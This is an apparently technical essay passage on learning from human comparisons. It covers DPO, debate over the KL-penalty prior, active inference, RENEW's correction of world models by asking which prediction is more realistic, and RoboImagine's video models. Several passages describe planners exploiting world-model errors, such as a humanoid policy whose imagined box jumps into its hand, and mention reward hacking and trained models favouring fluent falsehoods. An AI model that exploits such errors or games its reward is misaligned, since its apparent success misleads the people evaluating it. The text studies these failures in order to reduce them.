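Z is hard to compute because it sums over every possible reply. But it is the same for two replies to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between their rewards, so Z cancels. With w for the preferred reply, l for the other and σ for the logistic function, the loss for a pair is

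L = −log σ( β log [π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log [π(l)/π₀(l)] )

The example shows how this recovers the reward. With β = 1, the probability of the accurate summary rose from 20% to 61%, so its log ratio is 1.11. The vague summary fell from 79.9% to 33%, which gives −0.89. The two log ratios differ by 2, as in the reward column.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a pretrained generative model and human comparisons, but it doesn't put a literal prior on rewards. At the start of training, π equals π₀, so the implied reward is zero for every reply. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the formula can represent any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt, so it doesn't restrict which preferences can be learned. The loss doesn't hold the reward near zero either. If a person has compared a pair only once, the loss keeps falling as the implied reward difference grows in favour of the preferred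 reply, whatever the value of β. As with the reward models in the previous section, any pull towards the starting point comes from low learning rates and short training.

In experiments with models of up to 6 billion weights, DPO did at least as well as standard methods at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a conversation. It takes less computation because it doesn't train a reward model or sample replies during training. It doesn't obviously reduce the number of comparisons needed, since it fits the same Bradley–Terry model to the same kind of data as standard methods do.

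### Does the prior make the reward model's job easier?

In a comment on his work, Korbak suggested that web text may already be roughly in line with human preferences. If so, training only has to adjust the pretrained model slightly, and the reward model needs to be accurate only on text that resembles web text. A reward model that is accurate on all text may be unrealistic, so the prior helps by keeping outputs close to web text. Rafailov and colleagues similarly justify the penalty as a way to keep the language model's outputs where the reward model is accurate.

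The experiments in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fit this argument. Training with an ordinary reward model, which may overrate unfamiliar replies, worked much better with the KL penalty than without it. When the reward model was retrained to be pessimistic, training worked better without the penalty. So the penalty seems to compensate for a fault in the reward model, and it hurts training once that fault is gone.

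That result is also consistent with the critics' view. One commenter on the blog version, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, wrote that staying close to the original distribution "feels like more of a hack". On this view, developers should work out what they want and optimise that. For instance, if they want varied answers, they should reward variety, since web text is an arbitrary standard for how varied answers should be.

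Likely text can also be bad. Rafailov and colleagues note that a language model should learn about a misconception that half of people believe, but shouldn't repeat it in half of its answers. The formula for π* doesn't prevent this because, as *GARDO* (2025) points out, only the learned reward separates two outputs that are equally likely under the original model. If the reward model scores a fluent falsehood 1 point higher than an equally likely true answer, then with β = 1 the trained model will produce the falsehood 2.7 times as often as the true answer. The prior can compensate for the reward model's errors on gibberish, but not for its errors on ordinary mistakes, which are often harder to judge.

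The protection against strange behaviour is also weaker than it looks. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers a model π₀ that imitates a trusted person. In a new situation, a careful imitator can't be sure what the person would do, so it gives some probability to many actions the person would never take. If it gives such an action 1%, a policy that always chooses that action has a KL divergence of only ln 100 ≈ 4.6 from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the person. The paper proves that a small divergence from the imitator doesn't guarantee a small one from the person, and that more training data helps extremely slowly.

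In practice, the explicit penalty may matter less than the theory suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes evidence that, at the same distance from π₀, training with the penalty scores higher on the reward model than stopping early does, but no better by the true standard. Korbak had argued in the discussion of the 2022 blog post that stopping early also limits the divergence from π₀, and so also amounts to updating a prior.

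Much of the disagreement is about what the language model is for. Another commenter defended the penalty, arguing that feedback on complex questions, such as whether an answer is true, may never be reliable. Staying close to real data is also a sensible aim in itself if the goal is a model that predicts the world well. Korbak agrees that it may be only a means to an end if the goal is an agent that makes decisions. For a robot or a software agent, the case for the prior depends mainly on how bad the reward model is.

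### Active inference and its "prior preferences"

Active inference is a theory of perception and action from neuroscience and cognitive science. As Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) explain in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, it represents an agent's goals as a probability distribution over the states or observations the agent should reach, rather than as a reward function. The agent chooses actions partly to reduce the KL divergence between the states it expects and this distribution.

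Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, show how close this is to ordinary reinforcement learning. If p̃(o) is the preferred probability of an observation o, the agent behaves as if each step had the reward

log p̃(o) + (a bonus for gaining information)

This has almost the same form as VIPER's reward, which uses the video model in place of p̃. Shin and colleagues also learn p̃ from expert demonstrations.

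p̃ defines a single reward function. If it assigns a probability of 0.9 to a full cup and 0.1 to a spilled one, the full cup's reward is higher by ln 9 ≈ 2.2. The literature calls p̃ a "prior preference", but it isn't a prior over reward functions because it doesn't represent uncertainty about which one is right.

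## RENEW: correcting a faulty world model with comparisons

An agent with the right reward can still plan badly if its world model is wrong. Suppose a robot loses a point for every move before it reaches its charger. Going around a wall takes seven moves, and going through it would take three. The robot's recordings contain few collisions, so the world model wrongly predicts that the robot can pass through one section of the wall.

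| Plan | Predicted total | Actual total after 20 moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around the wall | −7 | −7 |
| Through the wall | −3 | −20 |

The planner chooses the wall, which is an example of model exploitation. This differs from reward hacking, which ReQueST's high-reward clips can expose, because the reward is correct and the error is in the model's prediction. Even a model that predicts 99% of moves correctly can fail this way, since a planner searching for high total reward tends to find the errors that raise the predicted total.

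Asking people which imagined clip is better doesn't fix the world model's error. A person may well prefer the clip where the robot arrives in three moves, even though that can't happen. The reward model may then learn to favour the spot where the robot crosses the wall. If the person rejects the clip because walls are solid, the reward model treats this as a dislike of something the robot did. DROPJ's labellers could skip such pairs, but DROPJ didn't use the skipped pairs to correct the world model.

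The same thing happens with real robots. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot inside a world model to pick up a box. One policy moved the hand into a lifting pose, and the imagined box jumped into its grasp. Another kept the hand at a distance while the box slid towards it.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer et al., 2026) defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. The paper proves that when policies can vary continuously, any model that doesn't rank all policies exactly as reality does is exploitable, except in trivial cases where every policy scores the same. The theorem doesn't establish how large the reversal is or whether a planner would find it.

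They also show that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the reversal can't exceed about h²δ, where h is the effective planning horizon in steps and δ is the largest error in the predicted probabilities for any single move. If δ is 0.001, the limit is 0.1 points for a 10-step horizon and 10 points for a 100-step horizon. But because δ is the largest error, one confident prediction that the robot will pass through a wall raises it to 1, and the guarantee is then of little use for planning more than a step ahead.

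### Asking which outcome is more realistic

Sim-OPRL penalises uncertain transitions, which also rules out good plans that pass through them. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead gives less weight to imagined segments with severe errors, and *WoVR* (2026) starts imagined runs near decisive moments so that fewer errors build up beforehand.

Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy proposed in July 2026 to correct the predictions themselves. In their method, RENEW, the labeller says which of two predicted transitions is more realistic, and the answer trains the world model. The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same, but the log-likelihood of a segment under the world model replaces its reward:

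ℓ(A) = Σ log p(s′ | s, a)

P(A more realistic than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)]))

The experiments used segments of one transition, for which the second formula reduces to p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

Suppose the robot moves into the wall, and the model gives a probability of 0.90 to passing through, 0.08 to stopping and 0.02 to vanishing. A person says that stopping is more realistic than passing through. The model gave this answer a probability of 0.08/(0.08 + 0.90) ≈ 0.08, so the loss is large, and training raises the probability of stopping relative to passing through. The answer provides no information about vanishing. Training on a single recording of the robot stopping at the wall would have raised the probability of stopping relative to every other outcome. This is one reason comparisons are an inefficient way to learn dynamics.

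RENEW therefore tries to collect comparisons only where the model is likely to be wrong. It starts with three pretrained world models and measures how much their predictions disagree. It then draws starting states in proportion to this disagreement, picks actions at random and samples several possible outcomes from the model. The labeller picks the most realistic outcome, which counts as a preference over each of the others. After a round of training, RENEW measures the disagreement again and collects new comparisons.

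Confident errors are the hardest for this procedure to correct. If all three models predict that the robot will pass through the wall, their disagreement is low, so the program rarely selects that case for comparison. When it does, every sampled outcome may show the same mistake, so there is no correct option to choose.

### Puzzles, mazes and two control tasks

The experiments used a simulated labeller instead of people. The labeller chose whichever prediction was closer to the true next state. Since that state was already available, the researchers could have trained the model on it directly. The experiments therefore measure how much information is lost when each observation is reduced to a comparison.

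The first test used world models trained from scratch on four puzzles from Jumanji, a collection of small simulated environments. The table shows prediction error, so lower is better.

| Puzzle | 1,000 observed transitions | 1,000,000 comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maze, 10 × 10 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| Sliding tiles, 5 × 5 | 0.662 | 0.011 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 0.0198 | 0.0181 |
| 2048 (merging tiles) | 1.206 | 1.202 |

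Bhamidipaty and colleagues conclude that matching 1,000 transitions takes around a million comparisons. This fits Sokoban and 2048 well, but on the sliding tiles the error with the comparisons was about a sixtieth of the error with the transitions.

The next test started from pretrained models and gave each method 100,000 comparisons.

| Puzzle | Before | Random questions | RENEW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
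| Sliding tiles, 3 × 3 | 1.320 | 0.419 | 0.207 |
| Sliding tiles, 5 × 5 | 3.966 | 1.819 | 1.689 |
| Sokoban | 0.0377 | 0.0428 | 0.0257 |
| Maze, 5 × 5 | 0.0233 | 0.0019 | 0.0018 |
| Maze, 10 × 10 | 0.0060 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Choosing questions by disagreement halved the final error on the small sliding puzzle but made little difference on the larger one or in the mazes. On Sokoban, random questions made the model worse. Neither method trains on the original recordings again, so new updates can overwrite correct predictions. Concentrating on uncertain states seems to reduce this forgetting.

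The most practical test used 1,600 labels to repair maze models that had each trained on 500 transitions. Each choice among four outcomes counted as three labels, so the labeller made only about 530 choices. In 10-by-10 mazes, the share of correctly predicted transitions rose from 87.6% to 97.2% with RENEW and to 93.2% with random questions. In 20-by-20 mazes, it rose from 87.9% to 94.9% with RENEW and to 93.2% with random questions. A map of one maze shows that RENEW also reduced the models' disagreement more than random questions did.

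RENEW's advantage disappeared in some other settings. When models learned from scratch with 10,000 labels, choosing questions by disagreement helped little, probably because the models were uncertain about everything. In two continuous control tasks, driving a car up a hill and swinging up a two-link arm, random questions did better when the labeller chose between two outcomes. On the arm task, the error fell from 39.5 to 15.1 with random questions and to 18.6 with RENEW. RENEW did better with eight outcomes, but both methods ended with larger errors than with two.

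None of these experiments ran a planner in the repaired model, so they don't show whether exploitation became less common. They do show that predictions improved in the places where exploitation is likely. In the largest mazes, about one transition in twenty was still wrong, and a planner might have exploited those errors.

### When to compare and when to observe

If a robot can safely try the action, observing the result is usually much faster than collecting comparisons. Christiano and colleagues reported a rate of roughly 1,000 answers an hour, at which a million comparisons would take 1,000 hours. A robot acting ten times a second, as the humanoid did, records 1,000 transitions in under two minutes. A single 20-by-20 maze has at most 1,600 transitions (400 positions and four moves), so trying each one once would reveal all of the maze's dynamics and require no more observations than the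 number of labels RENEW used.

Researchers can also collect observations that target the errors a planner exploits. Amigo and colleagues ran the humanoid policies that exploited the model's errors on the real robot, where the box stayed put, and added the recordings to the training data. Seven rounds added 4.4 hours of data to the original 16.5. In the published examples, the repaired model no longer showed the box jumping or sliding, and the final policy picked up the real box in 8 of 10 attempts.

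*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) found a similar error in a simulated task, where the world model predicted that a cube would stick to the arm after a missed grasp. Training on the planner's own attempts, including its failures, raised success from 92.7% to 95.0% with one world model and from 85.3% to 93.3% with another. Doing nothing succeeds 56% of the time on this task, so the second improvement is larger than it looks. The training reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it.

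More data doesn't always help the agent. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reports an experiment that alternated between updating a world model and updating a policy, using both real and imagined experience. The policy's success rate on one task fell from 59% to 46% and then to 14%.

The case for comparisons is strongest when trying the action is unacceptable but anyone can recognise the wrong prediction. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention a robotaxi that kept driving with a pedestrian trapped underneath. Nobody should collect more recordings of that, and anyone knows that a person under a car doesn't vanish. But comparisons can correct only errors that the labeller can recognise, and a clinician judging an untested combination of drugs, as in the Sim-OPRL example, may not be able to tell whether a prediction is wrong.

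Even ordinary physical errors can be hard to see. For *WorldPhy*, Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) collected more than 12,000 ratings of robot videos from four annotators with robotics experience. They note that violations can be brief and take up only a small part of the frame. They trained an automatic scorer on these ratings and used it to test 13 video models, all of which scored lowest on whether contact causes objects to move and whether unsupported objects fall. A grasping robot could exploit these errors, which are harder to spot than a robot walking through a wall.

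### Robot video models trained on feedback

Other researchers have used comparisons to train much larger world models, though without human labellers. *Learning Robotic World Models with Semantic and Visual Feedback* (Wu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) presents RoboImagine, whose world model predicts video from two initial frames, a sequence of robot actions and an instruction. For each case, RoboImagine generates four predictions under the same actions and ranks them using two kinds of feedback.

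The first kind of feedback comes from a fixed vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, which compares every pair of predictions and picks the one that shows more progress on the task. The program presents each pair in both orders to cancel any bias toward the first or second clip. The second kind measures how far each prediction is from the recorded future, both pixel by pixel and in features that approximate human perception. The program puts the two scores on a common scale, weights the comparison score at 0.25 and the distance score at 0.75, and makes the better predictions more likely.

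The table shows results on RT-1, a set of real robot recordings. Pixel accuracy is in decibels. The quality scores range from 0 to 10 and come from a separate vision-language model.

| Feedback | Pixel accuracy | Quality score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 21.37 | 7.04 |
| Comparisons only | 21.95 | 7.69 |
| Recorded frames only | 22.67 | 7.97 |
| Both | 22.57 | 8.30 |

The gain of 1.2 decibels with both kinds of feedback means roughly a quarter less squared error. Ordinary training for the same number of updates gave no improvement, ending at 21.31. But RoboImagine took 28 hours of GPU time and ordinary training took one, so the comparison doesn't show which uses computing time more efficiently. On BridgeV2, another set of recordings, accuracy rose slightly on the 32 cases used to choose the final model but fell slightly on 128 separate cases.

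The second row is the most relevant to RENEW. The vision-language model never saw the recorded future, yet its comparisons produced almost half the improvement in pixel accuracy that recorded frames did. This suggests that a judge can improve a video model's predictions without seeing what actually happened. However, most of RoboImagine's feedback comes from recorded frames, so the method is mainly a better way to use observations. *FutureWorlds* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) ranks alternative predictions only by their distance from recorded frames, and this also improved the predictions.

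RoboImagine's comparisons also carry the risk that RENEW was designed to avoid, because they reward task progress rather than realism. If the given actions would make the robot miss a cup, a clip in which it picks up the cup still shows more progress than an accurate one. The judge doesn't receive the actions, so it can't check whether they would work. Recorded frames counteract this where they exist. *Physical Canvas* (2026) handles the problem more directly by rewarding a world model for reproducing the recorded outcome, whether success or failure.

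The results also depend on which model makes the comparisons. In *PhyDetEx* (2025), 2,500 comparisons from a model trained to detect physical errors made a video generator's output more plausible. Comparisons from the general vision-language model that the detector was built on made the videos match their prompts better but worsened their physics.

RoboImagine doesn't learn a reward model. *RoboAlign-R1* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier system by some of the same researchers, learns one from 10,000 annotated videos but uses it to train the world model. Neither system uses the improved world model to learn what people want a robot to do. Wu and colleagues tested RoboImagine only on video prediction and left robot planning and control to future work.
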